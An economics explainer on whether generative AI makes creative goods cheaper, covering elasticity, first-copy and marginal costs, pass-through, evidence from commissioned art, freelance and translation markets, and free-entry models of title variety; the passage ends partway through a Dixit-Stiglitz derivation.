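# Why growing supply does not always lower prices: elasticity, cost structure and creative goods made with AI

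## Costs, prices and what "fixed demand" can mean

When a good becomes cheaper to produce, competition between sellers usually lowers its price. Generative AI, which produces text, images, music or video from a written request, has made many creative works much cheaper to make, so many people expect entertainment to become cheap. Whether it does depends on which cost has fallen, how buyers respond to price and how sellers compete.

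Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects in *Three Observations* (2025) that the prices of many goods will eventually fall dramatically, while luxury goods and a few limited resources such as land may become more expensive. Production costs are falling. Ang (2026), in *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?*, cites Chinese reporting that some companies in Hangzhou make 100-minute dramas with AI for under 20,000 yuan, about $2,980. But Albert Cheng, who runs the AI studio at Amazon MGM Studios, says in Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) that the savings there go into making more content, and that five movies now fit into the usual budget for one. Paul Menes, an entertainment lawyer, told Moneywise that, in his opinion, audiences will keep paying what they pay now while studios, platforms and investors take the gains. A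 studio that can make five films on the budget for one can charge less, release all five or keep the difference, so the cost saving alone does not determine whether prices fall.

### From costs to prices in the standard model

A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would take at each possible price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers would offer. CORE Econ's *Buying and selling*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, builds both from the trade in second-hand copies of a university course book. When the students who want a copy are ranked from the highest price they would pay to the lowest, the twentieth would pay up to $10. When the owners are ranked from the lowest price they would accept to the highest, the twentieth would accept $7. The curves cross at $8, where 24 students want to buy and 24 owners are willing to sell. At $10 there would be more copies for sale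 than buyers, and at $5 there would be too few copies.

Now suppose that every owner becomes willing to accept $1.50 less. The supply curve drops by that amount and crosses the demand curve at $7, with 26 copies sold. Buyers get $1 of the $1.50 reduction. This reasoning underlies the common expectation, and it is sound for identical goods with many sellers.

How far the price moves depends on two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought changes when the price changes by one percent, given here as a positive number. The University of Hawaii's *Price elasticity of demand and price elasticity of supply* defines the price elasticity of supply the same way, for the quantity offered. On the original supply curve for the course book, lowering the price from $8 to $7 (12.5 percent) cuts the copies offered from 24 to 20 (16.7 percent), so the elasticity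 of supply is about 1.3. When demand has a low elasticity, small changes in supply move the price a lot. CORE Econ's *Demand, elasticity, and revenue* gives an example from 1699, when Charles Davenant calculated that a harvest one-tenth short would raise the price of corn by 30 percent, which implies an elasticity of demand of about a third.

### The costs of one novel

A new novel has one seller, who sets its price. Suppose a writer spends $9,000 on working time, editing and a cover, then sells the book as a download and pays 50 cents a copy for payment fees and delivery. The $9,000 is the first-copy cost, the cost of making a work before any copy is sold, and it doesn't change with the number of copies sold. The 50 cents is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more copy. The average cost is the marginal cost plus the first-copy cost divided by the number of copies sold. At 4,500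 copies, it is $2.50 a copy, made up of $2 of the first-copy cost and the 50-cent marginal cost.

Suppose that 4,500 people would buy at $5, and that the number of buyers falls by 1,000 for each dollar added to the price and rises by 1,000 for each dollar taken off. Suppose also that AI tools could have cut the first-copy cost to $900.

| Price | Copies sold | Revenue minus 50 cents a copy | Profit, first copy $9,000 | Profit, first copy $900 |
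|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 5,500 | $19,250 | $10,250 | $18,350 |
| $5 | 4,500 | $20,250 | $11,250 | $19,350 |
| $6 | 3,500 | $19,250 | $10,250 | $18,350 |

The best price is $5 in both cases. Cheaper production has lowered the average cost from $2.50 to 70 cents, but readers still pay the same price. The first-copy cost affects the decision to write the novel. Once the novel exists, that cost is sunk, meaning no later decision can recover it, so it doesn't affect which price earns the most.

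Elasticity does affect the price. A cut from $5.00 to $4.90 is 2 percent, and it raises sales by 100 copies, or 2.2 percent, so the elasticity there is about 1.1. Revenue rises by $40, but the extra copies cost $50 to supply, so the writer is $10 worse off. With the same readers and the same straight demand curve, the elasticity at $2 would be only 0.27. Elasticity therefore describes demand for a good at a particular price, and "demand for novels is inelastic" is an incomplete statement without a price.

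The course-book model leaves all this out because, when the sellers are firms, its supply curve represents marginal cost, as CORE Econ's *Supply and demand* notes, and so excludes the first-copy cost. The gap between the two costs is wider for real creative goods than for the novel above. CORE Econ's *Innovation, information, and the networked economy* puts the cost of producing Michael Jackson's album *Thriller* at $750,000 in 1982, and the cost of each further CD at less than a dollar. The 2015 *Star Wars* film had a production budget of $200 million, and sending a digital copy to a cinema costs almost nothing. With costs like these, competition cannot push the price all the way down to marginal cost, because then nobody would recover the cost of the first copy. A volume from the National Academies Press, using recordings and mystery novels as examples, calls it inefficient to include the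 creator's royalty in the price, because the price then differs from what another copy costs society.

A cheaper first copy could still lower prices, though more slowly, by attracting new writers. If the writer earns $19,350 on an outlay of $900, other people will write novels. Under free entry, new sellers keep arriving until the typical newcomer expects no profit, and according to CORE Econ the price then settles at average cost, still above marginal cost. But average cost depends on how many copies each title sells, and newcomers take readers from one another, so a fall in first-copy cost may lead to lower prices or to more titles with fewer readers each. Novels are also differentiated goods, similar but not interchangeable. A novel with many close rivals faces more elastic demand, which limits what its writer can charge, but competition from newcomers has little effect on a novel that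 readers regard as unlike any other.

### Three costs that AI can lower

So it matters which cost AI has reduced. Most of the striking figures concern the cost of making a work once. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2026) puts the cost of generating book-length fiction near zero. Ang reports that Chinese state media counted more than 120,000 microdramas (serials told in very short episodes) in the first quarter of 2026, over 95 percent of them made with AI. The saving varies a good deal with how ambitious the work is. According to *«Цифровая пленка» за миллионы*, on the Russian film site Фильм Про, the head of the Korean studio Studio Meta-K said in November 2026 that the fees for using AI models on a 100-minute film can already reach 500 million won (about $366,000), and that AI companies are selling at a loss to win customers. Those fees are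 more than a hundred times the Hangzhou figure for a work of the same length.

Generative AI does little to reduce the cost of each further copy. For a digital file, that cost was already close to zero before generative AI arrived. Each physical copy of a successful American textbook costs about $12, according to CORE Econ, but that money pays for printing, storage and delivery, which a text generator does not do.

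Each commissioned piece, such as the novel's cover, has its own cost. An illustrator draws the cover for one client, and the next client needs a different one. The illustrator's hours can't be spread over many copies, so they are a marginal cost, and a tool that halves them lowers the cost of every piece sold. This case is closest to the market described in economics course books, and a price cut is easiest to predict here, though how much of the saving the client gets depends on the elasticities and on competition.

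Writing for Econlib in August 2025, Jon Murphy expects that when AI images can cost the user nothing, people will want pictures for purposes that were never worth paying an artist for, such as a cartoon of a bowling team or a joke image for a blog post. Murphy expects human artists to keep most of the valuable commissions, because AI interprets a client's wishes poorly. That second prediction is based on the models of mid-2025, and a reader immediately asked what would happen if they improved. The point about low-value uses doesn't depend on whether they do, and it means that a large rise in the number of images is weak evidence that artists have lost the same number of commissions.

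### Three meanings of "fixed demand"

Arguments about cheap entertainment often rest on a claim that demand is fixed. People use the phrase for at least three different things.

"Fixed demand" can mean that buyers take the same quantity at any price. *UH Microeconomics 2019* (Brown, Foreman and Scheiding, 2019) describes this as the extreme case, in which the demand curve is vertical. A class of 30 pupils who must each own the set novel comes close, since they buy 30 copies whether the price is $5 or $8. A seller without rivals has no reason to cut the price for such buyers. If many sellers hold copies of the same book, though, extra copies should drive the price down sharply, because a lower price doesn't attract more buyers to absorb the surplus.

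Fixed demand can also mean a fixed audience, with a total number of purchases, hours or dollars that does not grow when more works appear. Hours are the most plausibly fixed of these. The average American adult already watches nearly seven hours of video a day, according to McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*, and television and film have fallen from 61 percent of that viewing in 2019 to 50 percent. If the total is fixed, average sales per title must fall as titles multiply, but this does not determine the price. It also matters which total is fixed. A household that always spends $30 a month on novels buys six at $5 or ten at $3, so its elasticity of demand is one, not zero as on the vertical demand curve. Whether a total is fixed at all needs checking. In the sample of self-published fiction that Ginsburg and Dhillon studied, the number of books with sales in a quarter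 grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold.

Economists also use "fixed demand" in a third sense, to mean that the demand curve does not move. A microeconomics textbook from Macmillan distinguishes a change in price, which moves buyers along a given curve, from a change in income, tastes, quality or available substitutes, which shifts the whole curve. Demand can be fixed in this sense while prices fall and sales rise. When the writer cuts the novel from $5 to $4 and sells 1,000 more copies, the curve has not moved. Whether demand is fixed also depends on whether the claim is about one novel or all novels, because a large number of similar books can shift the curve for one novel to the left while the curve for all novels together stays the same.

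### Which price?

"The price of entertainment" is ambiguous too. The list price is the posted price of a title, ticket, device or subscription. The price per hour is what someone pays divided by the hours they spend watching, reading or playing. The quality-adjusted price accounts for changes in what the buyer gets for the money. Total household spending is everything a household pays for entertainment. These four measures can move in different directions at the same time.

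The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* explains the official American method for adjusting the consumer price index (CPI) for changes in quality. In its example, a $1,250 plasma television with a 42-inch screen replaces a $250 set with a 27-inch tube screen that shops no longer sell, so the posted price rises by 400 percent. Statisticians use a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to a television's price, and from this they estimate that the new set would have cost $1,345.02 in the earlier period. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by 7.1 percent.

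The same kind of comparison works for a household that has one streaming subscription and regularly buys novels. Suppose that in the second year the subscription costs more but has a better catalogue, which would have made it worth $13 a month at first-year prices. The household watches 30 hours a month instead of 20. Novels are cheaper, and the household buys four a month instead of two.

| Measure | Year one | Year two | Change |
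|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the subscription | $10 | $12 | up 20% |
| Price per hour watched | $0.50 | $0.40 | down 20% |
| Price of the year-two catalogue | $13 (estimated) | $12 | down 7.7% |
| List price of a novel | $5 | $4 | down 20% |
| Monthly spending on both | $20 | $28 | up 40% |

Entertainment became more expensive for this household as measured by the subscription price and the monthly bill, but cheaper by the measures in the other three rows. None of these measures is safe to use alone. The price per hour falls if people merely leave the television on for longer, and quality adjustment is much harder for a novel than for a television, because page count is a poor guide to what a reader values.

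Disputes over streaming often mix list prices with quality-adjusted figures. Techdirt's *Enshittification Ensures Streaming Prices Soar Faster Than Any Other Consumer Good* cites official data in which American subscription prices rose 29 percent in a year, against 2.7 percent for consumer prices generally. A commentator in the Moneywise article says that Netflix raised its prices five times in a decade while its production costs per hour fell "on a quality-adjusted basis". This comparison of a list price with a quality-adjusted cost is fair evidence that the savings did not lower the monthly bill, but it doesn't show whether viewers got less for their money, because the subscription price would have to be adjusted for quality too.

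## How much of a fall in unit cost reaches buyers

The effect of cheaper production is easier to see in commissioned art than in a streaming subscription, where one payment covers thousands of works. A tool that shortens an illustrator's work lowers the cost of every picture sold, and the client may or may not get part of the saving. Economists measure that part as pass-through, the change in price for each one-dollar change in unit cost. It can range from zero to more than one dollar, depending mostly on how many sellers compete and on the shape of the demand curve.

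### Many competing sellers

Suppose that cheaper production leads competing sellers to offer s percent more at every price. At the old price there is now more for sale than buyers want, so the price starts to fall. For each percent it falls, buyers take more (by the demand elasticity) and sellers offer less (by the supply elasticity). The surplus disappears when these two responses add up to s, which means that

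fall in price (percent) ≈ s / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

With s at 20 and a supply elasticity of 1, the results are as follows.

| Demand elasticity | Fall in price | Rise in quantity | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | down 20% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 7% | down 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | up 9% |

The formula is exact only for very small shifts. If the elasticities are constant along both curves, the true falls in price are 16.7, 11.4 and 4.5 percent.

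A fall in unit cost moves the same supply curve, except that the natural way to measure the move is downwards, in dollars. If every unit costs a dollar less to produce, sellers will offer at $7 what they used to offer at $8. Converting that dollar into a percentage of the price, and the percentage into extra quantity, gives

pass-through = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

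*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) traces this result to Jenkin's work on taxation in the early 1870s. A tax on each unit raises unit cost, so a formula for taxes also works, in reverse, for savings. For the second-hand course book in the previous section, supply elasticity at $8 was about 1.33 and demand elasticity about 0.67. The formula therefore gives a pass-through of two thirds, which matches the $1 that buyers got of the $1.50 reduction.

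When sellers compete and demand elasticity is zero, meaning that buyers take the same quantity at any price, pass-through is exactly one and buyers get the whole saving. Fixed demand in this sense therefore does not stop cheaper production from lowering prices, though people sometimes argue that it does. Pass-through is also one when each further unit costs the same to make however many are made, because competition then holds the price at unit cost whatever the demand elasticity.

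In illustration, AI saves time, and a time saving can lower prices a great deal even when illustrators would keep all of an ordinary cost saving. Suppose that illustrators work the same number of hours whatever they earn. Their supply elasticity is zero, so if drawing software becomes $10 cheaper per picture, they keep the $10. But if a tool halves the hours per picture, the same people finish twice as many, and the price must fall until clients buy them all. If demand has a constant elasticity of 2, the price falls by 29 percent and illustrators earn 41 percent more per hour. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price falls by 75 percent and hourly earnings halve. At an elasticity of exactly one, the price halves and hourly earnings do not change.

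### One seller

Many creative goods have a single seller, who chooses the price. Write P(q) for inverse demand, the price at which buyers will take q units, and c for the marginal cost, which is the same for every unit. The seller earns (P(q) − c) × q. The best quantity is the one at which an extra unit adds as much revenue as cost:

P + qP' = c

where P' is the slope of inverse demand. To see what happens when c changes, differentiate both sides with respect to c. This gives (2P' + qP'') × dq/dc = 1, where P'' is the rate at which the slope itself changes. The price moves by P' for each unit of quantity, so multiplying dq/dc by P' gives the answer:

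pass-through = 1 / (2 + qP''/P').

Pass-through here depends on the curvature of demand rather than its elasticity. Elasticity determined pass-through when sellers competed and unit cost rose with output.

If demand is a straight line, P'' is zero and pass-through is one half. The novel in the previous section had such a demand curve, a marginal cost of 50 cents and a best price of $5. If the payment company cuts its fee so that each copy costs 10 cents, the best price falls by half the saving, to $4.80. The saving of $8,100 on the first copy, by contrast, left the price at $5. The writer gains $1,840 from the lower fee and readers gain $920. Both figures are consistent with a general result in Weyl and Fabinger's paper. For a small cut in cost, a single seller gains the full saving on the units already selling, and buyers gain a further amount equal to the pass-through rate times that saving.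 The combined gains exceed the saving because the mark-up had been keeping away readers who would have paid more than another copy cost.

With constant-elasticity demand, pass-through is more than one, meaning that the price falls by more dollars than the marginal cost does. The seller's best price is the marginal cost multiplied by e/(e − 1), where e is the elasticity, which must be above one for a best price to exist. Suppose an illustrator whose style nobody else can match faces an elasticity of 3 and puts $40 worth of time into each portrait. The best price is one and a half times the cost, or $60. If the time falls to $20 worth, the best price falls to $30, so a $20 saving cuts the price by $30.

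At the other extreme, suppose 200 companies each need one certificate translated, each will pay up to $50, and only one translator can do the work. The translator charges $50 whether the job costs $30 or $3 to do. Pass-through is zero because a lower price would attract no more customers and a higher price would lose them all.

For demand of the form P = a − bq^k, where a, b and k are constants, pass-through is 1/(k + 1). When k = 1, the demand curve is a straight line and pass-through is one half. As k grows, more buyers have a maximum price close to a, and pass-through falls towards zero, the limit in which all buyers have the same maximum price.

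But if many translators can each do the job for the same 200 companies at the same cost, the price falls from $30 to $3. The companies would still buy the same 200 translations at any price up to $50, but they now get all of the saving instead of none. We therefore can't use fixed demand to predict how much of the saving reaches buyers without knowing who is selling.

Weyl and Fabinger suggest that niche products, which some people value far more than others do, tend to have demand that is strongly curved in the way that raises pass-through. When a product saves every buyer about the same amount of money, their maximum prices are similar, which lowers pass-through. By that reasoning, a sole seller of portraits of clients' own fictional characters would pass on more of a cost saving than a sole seller of routine business translations. This is a guess about the shape of demand, which cannot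 be worked out from the elasticity alone.

### Between one seller and many

Most markets for creative work lie between perfect competition and a single seller. Weyl and Fabinger describe them with a conduct parameter, which is the mark-up as a share of the price, multiplied by the market's elasticity of demand. It is 0 under perfect competition and 1 for a single seller. In a standard model where n identical firms make the same good and each chooses how much to produce, it is 1/n.

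In their general result, pass-through depends on three things. The first, taken from competitive markets, is how quickly unit cost rises with output and how elastic demand is. Pass-through is lower if cost rises quickly and demand is elastic. The second, taken from the case of a single seller, is the curvature of demand, whose effect is proportional to the conduct parameter. The third is whether sellers compete more or less intensely as prices change.

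If unit cost and conduct are both constant, only the curvature of demand can move pass-through away from one. With straight-line demand, pass-through is one half for one seller, two thirds for two, four fifths for four and nine tenths for nine. With a constant demand elasticity of 3, it is 1.5 for one seller and about 1.09 for four. In both examples, adding sellers lowers the mark-up and moves pass-through closer to one. Buyers therefore get more of the next dollar saved when demand is a straight line, but less when its elasticity is constant.

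The third part matters for differentiated goods. In a model where each consumer buys at most one product, Weyl and Fabinger find that sellers typically compete less hard when prices are high. This is because customers who leave a seller over a price rise mostly stop buying from any seller when prices are already high, but mostly switch to a rival when prices are low. So when a general fall in cost lowers prices, sellers compete harder, and prices fall further than the first two parts alone would imply.

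All of this applies to a saving that every seller gets. If only one illustrator among thousands has a better tool, the market price hardly moves and that illustrator keeps the saving. The price falls as the tool spreads, so a tool that becomes free to everyone at once is an unusually good test of how much of a saving reaches buyers.

### A leaked image model in China

Something close to that happened in October 2022. NovelAI had just launched a subscription service for generating anime-style images, at $10 to $25 a month. Three days later, hackers leaked its model and training code, and anyone with a suitable computer could then generate such images for free. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak to study Mihuashi, a Chinese platform for commissioned art. According to them, China had no domestic image generator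 at the time and restrictions kept people from using foreign ones, so the leak gave most artists and clients their first contact with the technology.

A client on Mihuashi posts a category, a description and a price range. Artists apply, the client picks one and pays when the work is finished, and the platform takes 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023 and sorted them by category and week. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-body standing drawings of a character, with orders for wallpapers. The leaked model was good at tachie, but the researchers thought it could not make wallpapers well enough. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in wallpaper orders after the leak from the change in tachie orders over the same weeks. Anything that affected both categories equally, such as the start of a school term, cancels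 out.

The reported changes are a 64 percent fall in the average price, a 121 percent rise in orders and a 56 percent rise in revenue. These figures are inconsistent if read as ordinary percentages, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36 percent of the old price would reduce revenue by 20 percent.

The paper's regression table shows where the discrepancy comes from. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effects on the logarithms of price, orders and revenue, then read the coefficients as percentages. The coefficients are −0.643, 1.21 and 0.567, and the first two add up to the third, as logarithms should. Reading a log coefficient as a percentage is nearly accurate for an effect of 3 or 4 percent, but badly wrong for effects this large. The correct conversion is to raise e, about 2.718, to the power of the coefficient, which for price gives 0.53, a fall of 47 percent. The table also includes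 conversions of the separate estimates for orders that an artist completed.

| Measure | Published change | Converted, all posted orders | Converted, completed orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | down 64% | down 47% | down 39% |
| Orders | up 121% | up 235% | up 223% |
| Revenue | up 56% | up 76% | up 97% |

So the price fell by less than the abstract states, and orders rose by much more. If the leak moved only the supply curve, both changes are movements along the demand curve, and its elasticity is 1.21/0.643, or about 1.9. Using completed orders instead gives about 2.4. Both values are well above one, so clients spent more in total even though pictures were cheaper.

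The figure for completed orders is more reliable. Across the two categories and the whole period, about 43 of the 124 orders posted in an average week led to finished work, so "revenue" for all orders is largely money that clients offered and never paid. Even for completed orders, Zhang and colleagues used the lower end of the client's posted price range, not the amount the client paid. For all orders, the lower end averaged 844 yuan (about $120) and the upper end 2,238 yuan.

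The mix of orders also changed. Prices for personal orders fell by 63 percent once converted, and the number of orders rose about nineteenfold. Prices for commercial orders, which come with wider rights to use the picture, fell by only 9 percent, and the number of orders rose by 48 percent. Part of the fall in the average price therefore comes from the growth in small personal orders rather than from a lower price for the same picture. Some of those orders must have come from people who would never have paid the old price, as elastic demand implies. But a simpler drawing is also a different good, so a quality-adjusted price would probably have fallen by less than 39 percent.

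The demand curve may also have shifted. The leak gave clients the same tool as artists, and clients who made their own pictures would have reduced orders and made demand look less elastic than it was. The publicity around AI art might have attracted new clients and made demand look more elastic. The statistics cannot resolve this, because the comparison has only one category on each side. Zhang and colleagues report standard errors of around a thousandth of a trillionth, which is an artefact of having so few groups, so their claim of statistical significance provides no further evidence. The estimate would also include the effect of any other event that winter that affected tachie but not wallpapers.

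Completed orders more than tripled while the price was falling, so artists must have been willing to take on at least three times as much work at a given price, unless the pictures had become much simpler. Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it, so newcomers with image generators accounted for little of the increase. The established artists' revenue rose by about 93 percent. This fits what we would expect if the hours per picture halved and demand elasticity were about 2, since the price would fall a good deal and the artists who saved time would also earn more. However, the study has no data on hours or costs, so it can show a large fall in price but not what fraction of the saving clients received.

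### Commission prices in 2025 and 2026

The Mihuashi study describes the first months of a technology that has since changed a great deal. Zhang and colleagues explained the artists' gains partly by the limits of the early tools, which could not make the small changes clients asked for, so clients still needed artists. Current image generators can edit a picture on request. If clients use them instead of hiring artists, the demand curve for commissioned work shifts to the left.

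When clients want d percent less at every price, the price also falls, by d percent divided by the same sum of elasticities as before. The number of commissions shows which curve has moved more, because a fall in artists' costs lowers the price and raises the number of commissions, as on Mihuashi, while a fall in demand lowers both.

On Upwork, a large online market for freelance work, writing projects fell by 32 percent in 2025 and translation projects by 20 percent, according to an analysis of 2.2 million postings cited in the Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. Earnings per job seem to have slipped earlier. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that freelancers in exposed writing occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month after the release of ChatGPT and earned 5 percent less, which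 works out at about 3 percent less per job. That drop is much smaller than the fall in China, and it covers only the first months after the release.

Freelancers who do simple graphic design report falling prices too. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), an interview study of freelancers in Bangladesh, describes an unwritten rule among one group of them that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. Sajjad Hossain, who described the rule and had moved from graphic design to academic writing, said that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down." Israt Jahan, who works in search engine optimisation and marketing, recalled clients who offer less for a design and say, "I can do this with AI, too." That threat can lower the price even if the client never carries it out and Jahan's own costs haven't fallen. In the example of the 200 companies, the translator's price stayed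 at $50 when the job became cheaper to do. If each company could get an acceptable machine translation for $10, most would no longer pay $50, and the price would fall even if the translator's costs had stayed the same.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this kind of pressure in 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared job categories before and after ChatGPT, according to how many of their tasks a language model could do. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who charged above the median had more work than those below it. By the last four quarters of the data, that gap had narrowed by 7.9 percent in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones. Over the whole period since ChatGPT, the estimate is only 3.2 percent and not statistically significant, so the change is recent or still growing. Experience, education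 and past reviews also became worse predictors of who gets hired.

This does not show that freelancers have cut their rates. Siddiq and Zhang observed posted hourly rates only once, in March 2026, and they describe such rates as stable over time. Also, 61 percent of the contracts had a fixed price, so the hourly rate usually was not the price of the job. But even if nobody posts a lower rate, the average client can pay less because work moves to cheaper freelancers. And if clients now see freelancers as closer substitutes, each freelancer faces more elastic demand, which lowers the mark-up over time.

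Professional illustrators' rates do not seem to have collapsed. *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (Creative Boom, 2026) surveyed about 403 illustrators, of whom around 42 percent had raised their rates in the past year and 18 percent had never raised them. The median day rate in Britain was £350. About 60 percent said that AI had affected their work or income, and one wrote that "no one will take on £400+ anymore." The survey can't show how far rates have moved because it has no earlier year for comparison. Its day-rate figures are also limited, since only 90 British illustrators gave a usable one and most illustrators charge by the project. Of the 342 who explained how they charge, just 41 use a day rate. The survey also misses people who have left the profession. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with a general halving of professional prices. But a rate that has stayed the same for several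 years has fallen relative to other prices, and a wider Creative Boom survey of creative workers found that rates had not kept up with costs.

Broader earnings data are consistent with this. In an April 2026 article for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Christos Makridis reported no clear short-run fall in earnings in the artistic occupations most exposed to language models, compared with less exposed ones. Hours worked changed more than earnings. These data include salaried jobs, where pay adjusts slowly, so they might not show a sharp fall in the price of a single commission. They also provide little information about which pictures clients have stopped ordering.

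Some prices have held partly because many buyers see a hand-drawn picture and a generated one as different goods. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of online communities for commissioned art, describes clients who pay for the artist's labour and skill as well as the finished picture, and who have trouble telling whether an artist used AI. These clients value an image less if it was made in a cheaper way. An artist who uses AI openly would have to charge them less, while one who uses it secretly can charge the old price and keep the saving as long as nobody finds out.

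Some artists respond by producing less. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that on Pixiv, a site where illustrators share their work, those who drew characters from franchises flooded with AI images cut their uploads more than others did. The study did not measure commissions or prices. But if illustrators also withdraw from paid work, the supply of human-made pictures shrinks, which supports the price for those who remain.

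Translation shows the most widespread downward pressure on prices, though the evidence is mostly opinion. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), with 1,322 respondents, describes a fall in prices that began in 2023 and became more visible in 2024. Freelancers expected prices to fall further, while translation companies expected them to stay fairly stable. The survey counts how many respondents report an increase or a decrease, not the size of the change, and its respondents are mainly freelancers and small companies. Companies' reported gross margins on translation still stayed at 38 percent. If their prices did fall, the steady margin suggests that they cut translators' pay in roughly the same proportion and passed the reduction on to clients.

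Clients may also pay less for translation because they are buying a different service. Translators and companies in the European survey said that more than half of their professional translation work now involves machine translation, often as post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft at a discounted rate. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, found the same shift among certified translators in Quebec in late 2025, who also frequently reported losing work and having clients who insist on AI tools. The average client could pay less even if the price per word of translation from scratch stayed the same, because fewer clients buy it. Whether clients gain depends on the quality of the corrected draft, and some translators in the European survey complained that clients now accept poor work.

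Some savings never show up in commission prices. Ryan Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks the spending of thousands of companies that use Ramp, an American expense-management platform. The share of their spending that went to online freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66 percent at the end of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and more than half of the businesses that used these marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 had stopped three years later. Among the companies that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar less spent on freelancers was accompanied by about three cents more spent on AI models. The AI output may be worse, staff have to spend time producing it, and the marketplaces sell much besides creative work, so this does not amount to a 97 percent price cut. But a company that used to pay $500 for a product description and now generates one for a few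 dollars saves a lot, even if every copywriter still working charges $500.

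## Cheaper first copies and a fixed audience

If demand for a novel stays the same, halving its first-copy cost does not change the seller's best price, as the first section showed. But the lower cost makes more novels worth writing. If readers don't buy more novels in total, each title's first-copy cost is spread over fewer sales. The average cost of a copy may then return to its original level, because the whole saving has gone into additional titles.

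The first-copy cost, F, does not appear in the single seller's pricing condition because it doesn't depend on the number of copies sold, but it determines how many buyers a novel needs to break even. At $5 a copy and a marginal cost of 50 cents, a writer who has to recover $9,000 needs 2,000 buyers, and one who has to recover $900 needs 200. When first copies become cheaper, writers therefore produce novels for audiences that were once too small to cover the cost. These new novels may change the price of older ones, but only by changing demand for them.

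### More titles for the same million sales

Suppose that readers buy a million novels a year, whatever the price and however many titles are on sale, and that all titles sell equally well. Perloff and Salop (1984), in *Equilibrium with product differentiation*, give the price at which the typical seller in such a market breaks even:

break-even price = marginal cost + (number of titles × first-copy cost) / total sales.

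Suppose there are 100 titles, each of which costs $40,000 to make and sells 10,000 copies, and each copy costs $1 to supply. The break-even price is $5 a copy, of which $4 covers the cost of making the title. Now suppose AI tools halve the cost of making a title.

| Cost of making the title | Titles on sale | Copies sold per title | First-copy cost per copy sold | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
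| $40,000 | 100 | 10,000 | $4 | $5 |
| $20,000 | 100 | 10,000 | $2 | $3 |
| $20,000 | 200 | 5,000 | $4 | $5 |
| $20,000 | 300 | 3,333 | $6 | $7 |
| $40,000 | 200 | 5,000 | $8 | $9 |

With 200 titles, the industry spends the same $4 million on first copies as it did at the start but gets twice as many novels. Beyond 200 titles, the average cost per copy is higher than before AI arrived, even though every novel is cheaper to make. The last row shows a writer who still spends $40,000 when rivals spend $20,000. To cover costs, that writer must either charge $9 a copy at average sales or sell twice the average number of copies at $5.

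The example fixes the number of purchases. If readers instead had a fixed $5 million to spend, 300 first copies at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, so the titles could not all recover their costs at any price. Even with free copying, $5 million would cover only 250 titles.

### Needing a price and being able to charge it

The $7 in the table is the price 300 sellers would need to charge, but they may not be able to get it. If the other 299 titles cost $5, a seller who asks for $7 loses readers, who have no reason to care how few copies the title sells.

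The price a seller can charge depends on how much more buyers value a work than the best alternative. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* presents a 2026 model in which content producers can set a different price for each consumer. That price is the difference between what the content is worth to the consumer and what the best alternative is worth to them. If an article is worth $12 to someone and the best rival article is worth $9, its producer can charge $3, regardless of what the article cost to write. Once AI is reliable enough, the best alternative is an AI answer, and if that is worth $11, the price falls to $1.

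Suppose the price stays at $5 with 300 titles on sale. Each sells 3,333 copies and earns about $13,300 after the cost of copies, about $6,700 less than its first-copy cost. The titles stay on sale because that cost is sunk, and any price above the $1 cost of a copy is better than withdrawing them. A digital novel can remain in a shop for decades. Sellers leave the market by not making the next title. If each year's sales go to that year's titles, the number of titles adjusts to the price, falling until 200 remain and $5 covers the first-copy cost again. If old titles keep selling, they take some of the million sales from new ones, and fewer than 200 new titles a year can cover their first-copy cost.

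Sellers may also stay and accept low pay. Suppose that $5,000 of the $20,000 goes on editing and a cover, and the other $15,000 is what the writer could have earned elsewhere in the same time. With 300 titles at $5, the writer has about $8,300 left after paying for the editing and cover. That is an economic loss of about $6,700, but someone who enjoys writing may accept it and start another book. If writers needed only their cash costs back, a price of $5 would support 800 titles. Low pay or unpaid work can therefore keep a market crowded for years without any rise in price.

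For the list price to reach $7, the extra titles would have to make demand for each title less elastic, so that a higher price would be more profitable regardless of what the seller needs to break even. This is possible in theory. Chen and Riordan (2005), in *Price and Variety in the Spokes Model*, found that more firms lead to lower prices if buyers value the product highly but can lead to higher prices if they don't. Readers would also have to keep buying a million novels at $7 when they could watch television, borrow a book or reread one. The break-even formula assumes they would, and it doesn't include the change in elasticity.

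### Free entry when every title competes with every other

Working out the price and the number of titles together requires a model of how readers choose. The best-known is in Dixit and Stiglitz's *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977). It assumes that readers like variety and spread their spending over all the titles on sale. A constant, σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily they replace one title with another. If one title's price rises 1 percent relative to another's, its sales relative to the other's fall by about σ percent.

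When there are many titles, a single seller's price has almost no effect on the market as a whole, so each title faces a demand elasticity of σ. The pricing rule for a seller with constant-elasticity demand then gives

price = c × σ/(σ − 1).

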